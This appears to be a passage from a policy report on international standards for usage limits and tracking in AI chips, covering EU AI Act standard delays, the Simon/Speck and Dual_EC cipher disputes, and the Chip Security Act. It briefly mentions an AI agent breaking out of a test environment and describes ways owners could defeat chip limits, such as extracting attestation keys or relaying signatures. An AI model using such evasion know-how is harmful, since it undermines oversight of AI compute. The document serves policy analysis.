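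Confidential computing isolates programs and data while a processor is using them, so a hospital can process patients' records on a cloud company's machine without the company seeing them. Nvidia brought this to its AI chips with the H100, which can attest to its own firmware and encrypts the data it exchanges with the main processor. Unlike most computer security, confidential computing treats the machine's operator as a possible attacker. A usage limit would have to do the same, but the chip would protect a regulator's rule from the chip's owner, rather than a customer's data from a cloud company.

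The protection has mostly been against operators who attack through software. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a home-made device, placed between a server's processor and its memory modules, to recover attestation keys from the traffic. The parts cost less than $1,000. An owner with such a key could sign reports for a machine that had no protection. The manufacturers had never promised that their chips would withstand this kind of physical attack. That position is reasonable if the owner is a cloud company with a reputation to protect, but much weaker if the owner is a government that intends to break an agreement.

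### ISO/IEC 27090: threats to the owner's AI

ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, is a full International Standard from SC 27, with a publication date of 14 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). It applies to organisations that develop or use AI, and its stated aim is to explain the consequences of attacks and how to detect and mitigate them. It is guidance, so a laboratory could not certify a chip against it.

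*ISO/IEC 27090*, a guide from the consultancy ISO27001security, lists at least a dozen threats, each with about a page of advice. They include poisoning (planting false data so that a model learns the wrong thing), evasion (crafting inputs that mislead it), prompt injection and model theft. Others are attempts to find out which data the developer used for training. Three annexes map the attacks to stages of a system's life, describe AI versions of conventional attacks, and cover federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data.

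None of the main clauses or annexes in that outline is about hardware, though the annex on conventional attacks may touch on it. Model theft can involve hardware, since someone with access to an accelerator might copy a model's parameters from its memory. A root of trust or encrypted memory would help protect against this, but the owner would choose these protections for its own benefit.

According to the ISO27001security guide, the standard covers attacks that concern the owner of an AI system, but not harm to users or third parties, or attacks by AI systems on other systems. It therefore doesn't address an owner who removes a usage limit, or an agent that breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company. According to the guide, it also largely disregards insiders. A company could follow all of the standard's advice for protecting its model against theft, poisoning and deception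 by others, and still switch off the limits on the chips that run it.

Project 25959, from SC 27's working group on security evaluation (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3), may prove more useful for testing. It would apply the Common Criteria's idea of attack potential to deep learning, and in September 2025 the working group asked the editors for a first working draft by November. Another project, 27115, concerns the security evaluation of complex systems. A cluster of 20,000 accelerators is such a system, and certifying each chip in it would not show that the chips add up their operations correctly.

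## The EU's AI standards and the time that consensus takes

A government that wanted to rely on a standard for constrained AI chips would first have to wait for a committee to write one. The European Union has already had to wait for standards to support its AI Act, and it changed the law when they were late. The Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a lift's safety equipment, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards.

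### From the request to the first standard

CEN and CENELEC are Europe's counterparts to ISO and IEC, and their members are the national bodies of 34 countries. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, which is separate from ISO and IEC's JTC 1. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI, with a deadline of April 2025. The final text of the Act appeared in July 2024, so the committee had to spend more than half of the time before the deadline writing standards for an unfinished law.

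These standards, called harmonised standards, have an unusual legal effect. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. A company may comply in some other way, but must then show the authorities that it does.

In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the officials had found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. Such problems take more than two months to fix, and in April CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026. The Commission nevertheless set a new deadline of August 2025 when it amended its request in June, and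 the committee also missed that deadline.

Adopting an existing international standard would have been quicker. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system, and ISO/IEC 42001 already covered the management of AI. But the Commission judged it unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's, so JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. The Commission could also find an ISO/IEC standard for constrained chips unsuitable, although such a standard would better fit one of its criteria, that requirements should concern a product's design and properties rather than the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

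CEN and CENELEC then tried to speed up the work. On 30 September 2025 their technical boards stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, as the trade union confederation ETUC (2025) reported. Two weeks later, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they decided that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts and that a draft that passed its public enquiry would skip the formal vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

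Skipping the vote means that if a draft passes the enquiry, the committee deals with the comments in the next version of the standard, so a national body that spots a mistake may see it published anyway. Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied that the package was exceptional and temporary, and that the working groups and the public would still see every draft.

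EN 18286 was the first of the standards to be published. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October, 41 months after the original request and 18 months after the first deadline. On 21 October the other standards were still in development, including one on risk management that CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* had expected to enter its enquiry soon after EN 18286. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It points their developers to a code of practice, which does not bring the presumption of conformity.

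### What the missing standards caused

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law of the same name entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. The law delayed the duties for stand-alone systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. It delayed those for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, by 12 months to 2 August 2028.

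The Parliament's note lists the missing standards among the Omnibus's stated reasons for the postponement, alongside problems in setting up national governance. The National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* puts more weight on member states' trouble appointing enforcers and the Commission's delay in issuing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, and a draft for consultation appeared on 19 May.

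The missed guideline deadline can't have started the postponement, because the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, before the guidelines were due. The standards had already missed two deadlines by then. The late guidelines did make the original date harder to defend. By the spring of 2026 companies had neither the standards nor the guidelines, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act* cites both gaps as reasons the August deadline was unrealistic.

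The late standards gave the EU a strong reason to postpone the Act's duties, but did not force it to. The duties can apply without harmonised standards, and Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards are lacking. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that it was worried about the delay but had no plans to write common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps issue guidance.

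A regulator that wanted limits in AI chips would find it harder to work around a missing standard. A company without a harmonised standard can still write its own risk management procedure and defend it. But chips from several makers can't add up their operations across a cluster unless they exchange counts in the same format, and no maker can set that format alone.

### How the delays add up for a chip

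JTC 21 was not unusually slow. The start dates in the table below mark slightly different events: the project authorisation for IEEE 7009, the start of preliminary work for TS 8200, and the Commission's request for EN 18286. TS 22440 replaced an earlier project, so committee work on its subject began earlier than the table shows.

| Project | Start | Publication | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7009, fail-safe design | June 2017 | July 2024 | 7 years 1 month |
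| ISO/IEC TS 8200, controllability | August 2021 | April 2024 | 2 years 8 months |
| ISO/IEC 27090, threats to AI systems | 2022 | October 2026 | About 4 years |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, functional safety and AI | May 2024 | None; Part 3 was in committee in April 2026 | 1 year 11 months by then |
| EN 18286, quality management | May 2023 | July 2026 | 3 years 2 months |

Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* gives 18, 24 or 36 months as the time an ISO standard takes. Even the fastest finished project, TS 8200, took closer to 36 months than to 24, and it is only a Technical Specification.

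Designing a new chip takes two to three years, and a maker that waits for the standard can't start until the committee finishes. If a committee starts in January 2027 and takes three years, design begins in January 2030 and the first constrained chips appear between January 2032 and January 2033. If the previous generation then stays useful for Petrie and Aarne's 2.7 to 3.9 years, constrained chips would come to dominate frontier training between autumn 2034 and the end of 2036. If the committee took as long as IEEE 7009 did, all of these dates would be about four years later.

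A short delay in publishing a standard can also delay the hardware by much longer. Suppose a chip maker releases a new generation every year and has to finalize each design by the end of June. If the standard slips from May to July, the limit it specifies has to wait for the following year's chip.

The maker could save time by starting from a draft of the standard. If its designers began 18 months before publication and a late change forced a year-long redesign, the chip would still arrive six months sooner than if they had waited, but the maker would have paid for part of the work twice. For an advanced chip, a new set of the masks that print its circuits can cost tens of millions of dollars. Few companies would take that risk unless a government shared the cost or guaranteed to buy the chips.

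The committee could reduce the risk by first settling the parts that must be in silicon, such as the connection to the computing units and the storage for keys. The rule format and the method of counting operations could wait, because the maker can change those in firmware. Firmware licensing on existing chips would avoid the design cycle, and if it took only the year that Petrie estimated, developing the product would take less time than writing the standard.

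### Who can afford to take part

ISO, IEC and IEEE do not normally pay the experts who write their standards. Employers cover the experts' time and travel, or the experts cover it themselves. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who make, use or compete with AI standards. One said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process, which is more than half of a three-year project.

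Large companies also influence the votes, because a multinational can place staff on several countries' national committees and argue for the same position in each. Members from poorer countries often abstain because they can't follow the work closely enough. Some leading AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent, however, since their products work without common standards. Chip makers have more experience with standards bodies and more to lose from a usage limit, so they would probably dominate a committee on constrained chips.

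More open participation can slow the work. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described newcomers who joined late and reopened questions the group had almost settled. A committee on constrained chips would face this problem if human rights groups or smaller countries joined only after the draft began to attract attention, so it would do well to pay for their participation from the start.

The balance of interests in JTC 21 is still disputed. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate it. The Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants. Both could be right, because the questionnaire counted participants, not the hours they worked. One industry expert working 80 hours a week puts in as much time as 16 civil society experts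 working five hours each. The "independent" group could also include consultants with industrial clients, which is why the campaigners want consultants to disclose whom they represent.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who the expert works for. Minutes and working documents aren't public either, and the Commission argues that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

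The EU pays for some opposing voices by funding four organisations that represent consumers, environmental groups, trade unions and small businesses. The consumer body ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year on average and the trade unions' ETUC about €366,000. These sums have to cover standards on every subject, not just AI. According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), the organisations can send experts to working groups and comment on drafts, but they are only observers in the technical committees. They have still gained some influence. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and ETUC leads a smaller task group on inclusiveness. ISO and IEC would have to find their own money for similar support.

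Reading the finished standards costs money too. ISO and IEC sell most of theirs, while IEEE gives some away. TS 8200 costs 159 Swiss francs, which is little for a chip maker, but an independent researcher looking for flaws in a constrained chip might need that document and a dozen others it refers to. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission reads the ruling as applying only after it has cited a standard in the Official Journal, so the ruling doesn't open up standards while they are still drafts, when outside criticism would be most useful. The ruling also wouldn't open up a standard that companies or governments adopted by contract.

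Patents can add to the price of the chip itself. ISO and IEC's shared policy lets the owner of a patent that a standard needs license it for free, license it on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or refuse. If the owner refuses, the committee has to remove the patented technique from the standard. A company that held the patent on the best tamper-detecting enclosure could therefore keep that design out of the standard without winning a vote. IEEE asks patent owners for a letter of assurance with similar choices. In 2015 it restricted when an owner who had promised a licence could ask a court to stop sales, and in 2023 it relaxed that restriction.

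Neither body sets the royalty. If an accelerator costs $30,000 and three patent owners each charge 1% of the price, the royalties add $900, or 3%, not counting the cost of the extra circuits. That is more than the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne think developers could easily bear without a regulation. A government that wanted the limit to be widely used could buy the patents or fund a design that its owners license for free.

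### Whether formal bodies suit frontier AI

Cihon argued for formal standards bodies in 2019 because they know how to bring experts to agreement and have already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. He thought they could build trust between rivals, too. An agreed definition or measurement can lead to a stronger agreement later, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol. Rival governments could, for example, adopt a method for counting the operations in a training run before they agreed on any limit. Cihon also argued that a laboratory could reveal something about its safety practices, without publishing its research, by committing to a known standard.

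Roberts and Ziosi are less hopeful about using these bodies for new technology. They studied standards for fairness in language models and found that the models change faster than committees can work, and that experts have not yet agreed on what the standards should say. They recommend that ISO and similar bodies concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, which are already well understood, and mainly write standards for processes and management. They would leave detailed technical specifications to quicker organisations, such as industry consortia and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up.

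They don't want to replace the formal bodies altogether, even though the IETF's internet standards succeeded and ISO's largely failed. Companies had their own reasons to adopt the IETF's work because computers need common protocols to exchange data, but an AI developer can sell its product without a safety standard. Governments already refer to formal standards in their laws, and certification schemes check compliance with them, so the formal bodies can put pressure on developers that a new consortium could not.

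Fairness may be an especially hard case, and Roberts and Ziosi do not claim it represents the whole field. One interviewee noted that a common American test for discrimination in hiring would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. No such conflict arises over whether a chip stops when its allowance reaches zero. Another interviewee described the traditional work of standards bodies as purely technical: "Here is the measurement. Here is the metric." A usage meter fits that description much better than fairness.

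But hardware limits are also too new to count as trailing-edge. Without a working flexHEG to study, a committee that standardised the flexHEG rule language now would be guessing. A licence format comes closer to that description, because engineers have understood digital signatures for decades. If the formal bodies followed Roberts and Ziosi's advice literally and wrote only process and management standards, they would produce more documents like ISO/IEC 42001, and somebody else would have to specify the chip.

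A safety institute or a national standards agency could write the first draft. NIST has begun to publish "zero drafts", preliminary texts that are opened to wide public comment before going to a standards committee, to involve more people and save the committee time. Some civil society groups doubt that comments at this stage have much influence compared with a seat on the committee. Roberts and Ziosi also found that the safety institutes' ties to the formal standards bodies appeared weak, although two outside groups, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, have formal links with ISO/IEC's AI committee.

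A safety institute could also keep control of the details after a standard is published. An ISO/IEC standard might require a chip to pass a tamper test that the institute writes and updates whenever someone finds a new attack. If the standard cites a dated edition of the test, updates don't apply until the committee revises the standard. Citing the latest edition would let the institute change the requirements for every chip maker without another committee vote. A rival government would have good reason to object to that, especially if the institute belonged to the country that designs most of the chips.

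Defenders of slow consensus argue that it gives a standard wider acceptance, and Roberts and Ziosi largely agree. They warn that fast-track procedures weaken consensus and make it easier for companies to push a text through without proper scrutiny, and that these procedures would still be slower than a consortium. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several of the key people involved had spoken out against JTC 21's shortcuts, and their opposition supports the warning.

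But agreement in a committee does not guarantee that anyone will use the standard. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that most international AI standards had few adopters, with ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception. The case for waiting for consensus is stronger for a limit that rival countries would have to accept in their own data centres, because an unwilling country can refuse to buy the chips or can build its own.

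Even there, the benefit comes from answering objections, which takes only part of a committee's time. The October 2025 package saved time by postponing its answers to objections. A committee on constrained chips could instead save time by starting from a tested draft, limiting the first standard to a licence format and a meter, and paying enough experts to work on it full-time.

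## Disputes over trust: the Simon and Speck ciphers and controls on AI chips

A standards proposal can fail because committee members distrust the people who wrote it, even when the committee has enough time to consider it. In April 2018, a working group of SC 27, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for security, dropped the Simon and Speck ciphers after three and a half years. Nobody had broken either cipher, but the designers worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA), and many of the group's experts thought they were withholding information. Proposals to track or limit AI chips now meet similar suspicion.

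### Two ciphers without an explanation

Simon and Speck are block ciphers. They encrypt data in fixed-size blocks by repeating a simple step, called a round, dozens of times. The NSA published both in 2013 for devices with little computing power. The following year, SC 27 began considering them for ISO/IEC 29192-2, its standard for such ciphers. The standard already contained one cipher from Orange Labs and one from Sony, as Tech Monitor notes.

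Designers of a new cipher normally explain which attacks they tried and how they chose the number of rounds. The NSA gave no such explanation for Simon and Speck. ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* calls such an explanation "mandatory best practice" and adds that the proposal came shortly after the public learned about an NSA back door in an earlier standard.

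That standard included Dual_EC, a random number generator. Programs use such generators to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys. In *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, Ashur and Luykx write that NSA designed Dual_EC, that it was backdoored, and that it became an ISO standard in November 2005, before NIST adopted it.

A toy version shows how the back door could work. The real generator uses points on an elliptic curve, but the remainders left when powers of whole numbers are divided by 101 behave the same way. The two public constants are *Q* = 2 and *P* = 27. The generator has a secret state *s*, outputs *Q*^*s*, and then replaces *s* with *P*^*s*.

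1. The state is 5, so the output is 2^5 = 32.
2. The new state is 27^5, which leaves 39.
3. The next output is 2^39, which leaves 18.

Someone who sees the output 32 should not be able to predict the next output, 18. But whoever picked the constants may know that 2^7 leaves a remainder of 27. That person can raise 32 to the seventh power and take the remainder, 39, which is the new state because (*Q*^*s*)^7 equals (*Q*^7)^*s*, or *P*^*s*. They can then compute every later output. In the toy version anyone can find the 7 by trial and error, but on the real curve no known method would find it in a useful time.

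The standard printed the real constants without saying where they came from. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the danger in 2007. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 included an NSA memo that described getting the generator standardised as "a challenge in finesse", and NIST withdrew the generator the next year. Nobody has published the secret number, so the case against NSA rests on the design, the unexplained constants and the leaked papers, which most cryptographers found sufficient.

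### Three ballots and a cancellation

Tomer Ashur and Atul Luykx, both cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium, took part in the SC 27 meetings as experts. Ashur publicly criticised the NSA, so their account is an opponent's, but the vote counts don't depend on their opinion.

Two of the NSA designers became the project's editors, so they were in charge of answering comments on their own ciphers. At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, about half of the experts who had commented said they did not yet understand the ciphers' security, and most of them wanted a design rationale. One of the editors replied that providing this wasn't the designer's job. The head of the US delegation had worked on the standardisation of Dual_EC. According to Ashur and Luykx, who quote the exchange from memory, she called Dual_EC the elephant in the room, said that NSA had apologised, and thought it was time to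 move on.

The editors did make concessions, and the national bodies voted three times:

| Ballot | Concession beforehand | For | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | Variants with 48-bit blocks removed | 15 | 8 | 65.2% |
| Autumn 2017 | All blocks under 128 bits removed; a design rationale published | 15 | 7 | 68.2% |
| Early 2018 | None; the editors refused to explain further | 14 | 8 | 63.6% |

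Removing the small block sizes answered a valid technical objection. With 48-bit blocks, two encrypted blocks are likely to match after about 2^24 blocks, or 100 megabytes, and each match reveals something about the original data. With 64-bit blocks, a match becomes likely after about 34 gigabytes, which a busy connection can still reach. But the small variants had also been the ciphers' main selling point, since NSA had always advertised how efficient the ciphers were at those sizes.

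The design rationale made matters worse. It mostly cited other people's published attacks, and its figures on the number of rounds didn't add up. One variant of Simon with 128-bit blocks has 68 rounds. The designers wrote that a single statistical pattern stays useful to an attacker for 37 of them, that many patterns together might add 50% in the worst case, and that an attacker can also get past the first and last rounds. That comes to

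37 × 1.5 + 2 = 57.5 rounds,

which leaves a safety margin of 15%, although the same paper claimed more than 25% for every variant. When experts pointed this out, the designers changed the 50% to 25%. The attack then reaches 48.25 rounds and the margin becomes 29%. They did not explain how they had arrived at either percentage, so nobody else could tell which margin was right.

The experts also asked whether NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors wouldn't answer. NSA may have had an innocent reason, because an honest answer would have shown other countries how far its methods were ahead of public research. Neal Ziring, a technical director at NSA, defended the ciphers by saying that the agency had analysed them for several years and academics had studied them since. No published attack breaks the full 128-bit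 versions. But the experts could not check NSA's internal analysis, and after Dual_EC they were unwilling to take its word.

The second ballot had reached the two-thirds support that can settle doubts about consensus, but the working group judged that sustained opposition remained and ordered a third ballot. After the third ballot failed, 16 countries met in Wuhan. Eight voted to cancel the project, four wanted another draft and four abstained. In its written reasons, the working group cited a stalemate and harm to ISO's reputation, and said the decision was not a judgment on the quality of the algorithms.

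In the first ballot, 26 national bodies abstained, many probably because they lacked the expertise, so votes against from only eight of the 49 were enough to stop the draft. Even the most favourable ballot, with seven of 22 votes (32%) against, would have failed at the later enquiry stage, where no more than a quarter of votes may be negative.

### A second committee says yes

In November 2018, seven months after the Wuhan meeting, ISO published standards for using Simon and Speck in radio-frequency identification (RFID), the technology in shop tags and access cards. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* presents them as especially important to the industry alliance that promotes RFID tags. The responsible committee, SC 31, which handles automatic identification, confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024, according to Genorma.

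According to the catalogue entry, the standard also supports several block lengths. Simon's longest block is 128 bits, so these must include some of the shorter blocks that the editors had given up in SC 27. That concession evidently didn't bind SC 31, whose members may have had good reasons to allow shorter blocks, since a tag that sends a few bytes will never produce 34 gigabytes. The precedent matters for constrained chips because a sound design that one committee rejects for political reasons could be adopted by another, but so could a bad design, if the second committee's voters know less about security.

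### What the Chip Security Act would require

The United States is preparing its own rules to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would, according to its official title, have the Secretary of Commerce "issue standards" on chip security mechanisms. These would be government regulations, and the bill mentions neither ISO nor IEEE. As introduced in May 2025, it gave the Secretary 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip before export. The Secretary would then study further measures, including ways to verify a chip's workload and to change how illicitly acquired chips work. Both come close to the hardware limits that researchers have proposed.

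By the summer of 2026 the bill had become milder. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version offered by the bill's sponsor in June, allows a year and requires only reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Regular on-site audits, attestations from a trusted company or a signal showing the chip's location could satisfy this requirement. The text no longer mentions workload verification. It also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (a limit that makes a chip work only in certain places) or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware.

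The changes made the bill cheap and popular. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost the government about $12 million by 2031, mostly for ten extra staff. The committee had approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In July the Senate's managers prepared to add it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office, and by November The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) listed it in the Senate version. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final package, and The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* quotes people who said that the text had changed little. Congress still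 had to pass the package.

Meeting the bill's one-year deadline would require working much faster than any of the committees in the previous section. The bill avoids their delays partly because the countries that would receive the chips have no vote on it.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

The signal method relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a nonce, as in remote attestation, and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

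Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling in each direction on average, so the chip is within

5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres.

A limit of 1,000 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, and everywhere north of it. The chip is probably much closer than the limit, because cables take detours and signing takes time. If signing took 4 milliseconds, the calculated limit for a chip in the next room would be 400 kilometres.

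The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a chip can look farther away than it is but not nearer. A fast reply therefore shows that a chip is close to the landmark, but a slow one might come from a smuggled chip or a congested network. The method is also less useful near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a chip in China, which leaves the chip little time to sign the reply.

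The calculation assumes that the signal travels through fibre for the whole route. Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast, so an owner with a chain of microwave links could answer within 10 milliseconds from 1,500 kilometres away. A standard would have to specify the signal speed used in the landmark's calculation.

Location verification locates the key that signs the reply, which may not be where the chip is. An owner who extracted the key could put it in a laptop in Singapore and run the chip in Shenzhen. The TEE.fail attack showed that extracting such keys can be cheap, so location verification needs the same tamper resistance as a usage limit.

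Supporters and critics disagree about whether the feature would make chips less trustworthy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that signal-based checks protect privacy and would let American companies export more, because officials could permit sales they would otherwise have to refuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit anything chipmakers add to the chips. The warning applies more strongly to the original bill, which required location verification on every exported chip, than to the June version, which would also allow an inspector to check chips against a list of serial numbers.

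### The H20 and the kill switch

China's internet regulator reacted before Congress had voted on anything, summoning Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with US export controls. The regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, the regulator demanded documents about the alleged back door. It did not publish evidence that the H20 had one.

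Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered within a week in a company blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes the post as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public. Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". His "should not" rules out most of the designs that a standard for constrained chips would cover, including Petrie's embedded off-switch. He accepted features like the one that finds a lost phone, because they are optional software that the user controls.

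He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device from 1993, as a cautionary tale. The NSA designed it so that the US government could use a stored copy of each chip's key to decrypt conversations. Foreign buyers had little reason to want one, and a researcher soon found a way to use the chip without giving the government access. The government abandoned it within a few years.

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional program that lets customers monitor their chips. The company confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Three months later, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable.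 Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course the company could track its chips. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips' locations. The tool already covered more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* called the company's new openness to export limits a notable shift. Nvidia can still say that the tool is software and doesn't turn anything off, but it is no longer optional for these customers, so only half of the distinction that Reber drew in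 2025 still applies to them.

The bill's wording on kill switches would not reassure a suspicious government either. The June text provides that nothing in it *directs* the Secretary to require one, which is weaker than forbidding it. It also lets the Secretary require enhanced mechanisms later. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require every advanced processor to check that it has a licence before going online. Offline licensing for AI chips works on nearly the same principle. Chinese officials who suspected in 2025 that tracking would lead to remote control had no proof about the H20, but their concern about where American policy might go was not unreasonable.

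### Needing the consent of those it may be used against

A limit on AI chips is useful mainly against owners who don't want it. But the countries and firms that own the chips, or expect to buy them, take part in the vote on whether the limit becomes an international standard. Even Germany, an American ally, opposed the Trusted Platform Module, and China has much more reason to object to a limit that an American company builds and an American agency might operate.

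Countries that distrusted Simon could use another cipher, but they still tried to keep it out of the standard. The owner of an AI chip can't avoid a built-in limit by switching chips if every competitive chip has it. Chipmakers also have a conflict of interest, because a maker whose chips enforce a foreign government's limits loses customers to one whose chips don't.

Rivals sometimes accept limits on themselves in exchange for the same limits on others, and flexHEG is based on that bargain. The June text of the Chip Security Act doesn't offer it, because it exempts chips inside the United States and lets the requirements vary by region and buyer. Those terms make sense for an export control, but as a draft world standard they would probably do worse than Simon and Speck did.

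### The proposed remedies, tested on the ciphers

Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have a public design so that anyone can search it for a back door. Simon and Speck had public designs from the start, and dozens of academics studied them, but the experts lacked the reasoning behind the designs. An open chip design would therefore need an explanation of every constant and a record of what the designers tried and rejected. Unlike a cipher, which anyone can program themselves, an advanced chip can be manufactured by very few, so it would also need proof that the factory made it as published.

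Sharing the keys among several governments, as flexHEG's signed updates would, prevents any one government from abusing a key that everyone knows about. It would not have helped with Simon and Speck, because people suspected a hidden weakness, not a hidden key. A related method would have worked for Dual_EC. If several rival countries had each contributed a secret step to making the constants, nobody could have known the number linking them unless all the countries conspired. The sharing has to be between real rivals, though, whereas the Clipper chip's stored keys were split between two agencies of the same government.

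Narrowing the scope helped Simon and Speck a little. When the editors dropped the variants with smaller block sizes, opposition fell from eight countries to seven, then returned to eight. Opponents had shifted from objecting to the technology to objecting to the conduct of the people behind it, which removing variants couldn't address. Scope mattered more in SC 31, where the ciphers were for RFID only. A control on AI chips that applied only to very large clusters would similarly leave most buyers unaffected, but the countries most likely to object are the ones that plan to build such clusters.

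Simon and Speck had years of independent evaluation. Evaluators can find flaws, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists if the designer may know methods that they don't. This worry is smaller for a licence meter made of well-understood parts than for a new cipher, and it would be smaller still if each rival bloc's laboratory could examine the chips and publish its findings. A certificate from one country's laboratory would convince mainly that country's allies.

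The AES cipher is a more encouraging precedent. When the United States needed a new general-purpose cipher in 1997, NIST held an open competition. Fifteen teams entered, attacked one another's designs in public, and had to explain their choices. NIST picked the entry of two Belgians in 2000, and it is now used nearly everywhere, including China. Although NIST is a US agency, it had not entered a design of its own and had nothing to keep secret. A government that wants other countries to accept a chip limit might do better to pay for a similar competition than to submit its own draft.

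### Sanctions and who may take part

People can build trust in a meeting only if the law allows them to attend and talk. ISO and IEC are based in Geneva, and a country votes through its national body even when some of its companies are under US sanctions. IEEE is an American organisation and has to follow US export controls and sanctions.

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on its Entity List, which restricts transfers of American technology to listed companies. IEEE then barred Huawei employees from reviewing and editing papers for its journals, because reviewers see unpublished technical work. They could still attend IEEE standards meetings, but Chinese scientists protested, and a prominent professor at Peking University resigned from IEEE editorial posts. A few days later the Commerce Department clarified that its rules did not cover reviewing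 and editing, and IEEE lifted the ban.

The legal question about standards took longer to settle. American companies weren't sure what their engineers could say in standards meetings with Huawei's, so some held back. In June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed them to share certain technology with Huawei to develop standards. It extended the permission to other companies on the Entity List in 2022 and broadened it again in 2024.

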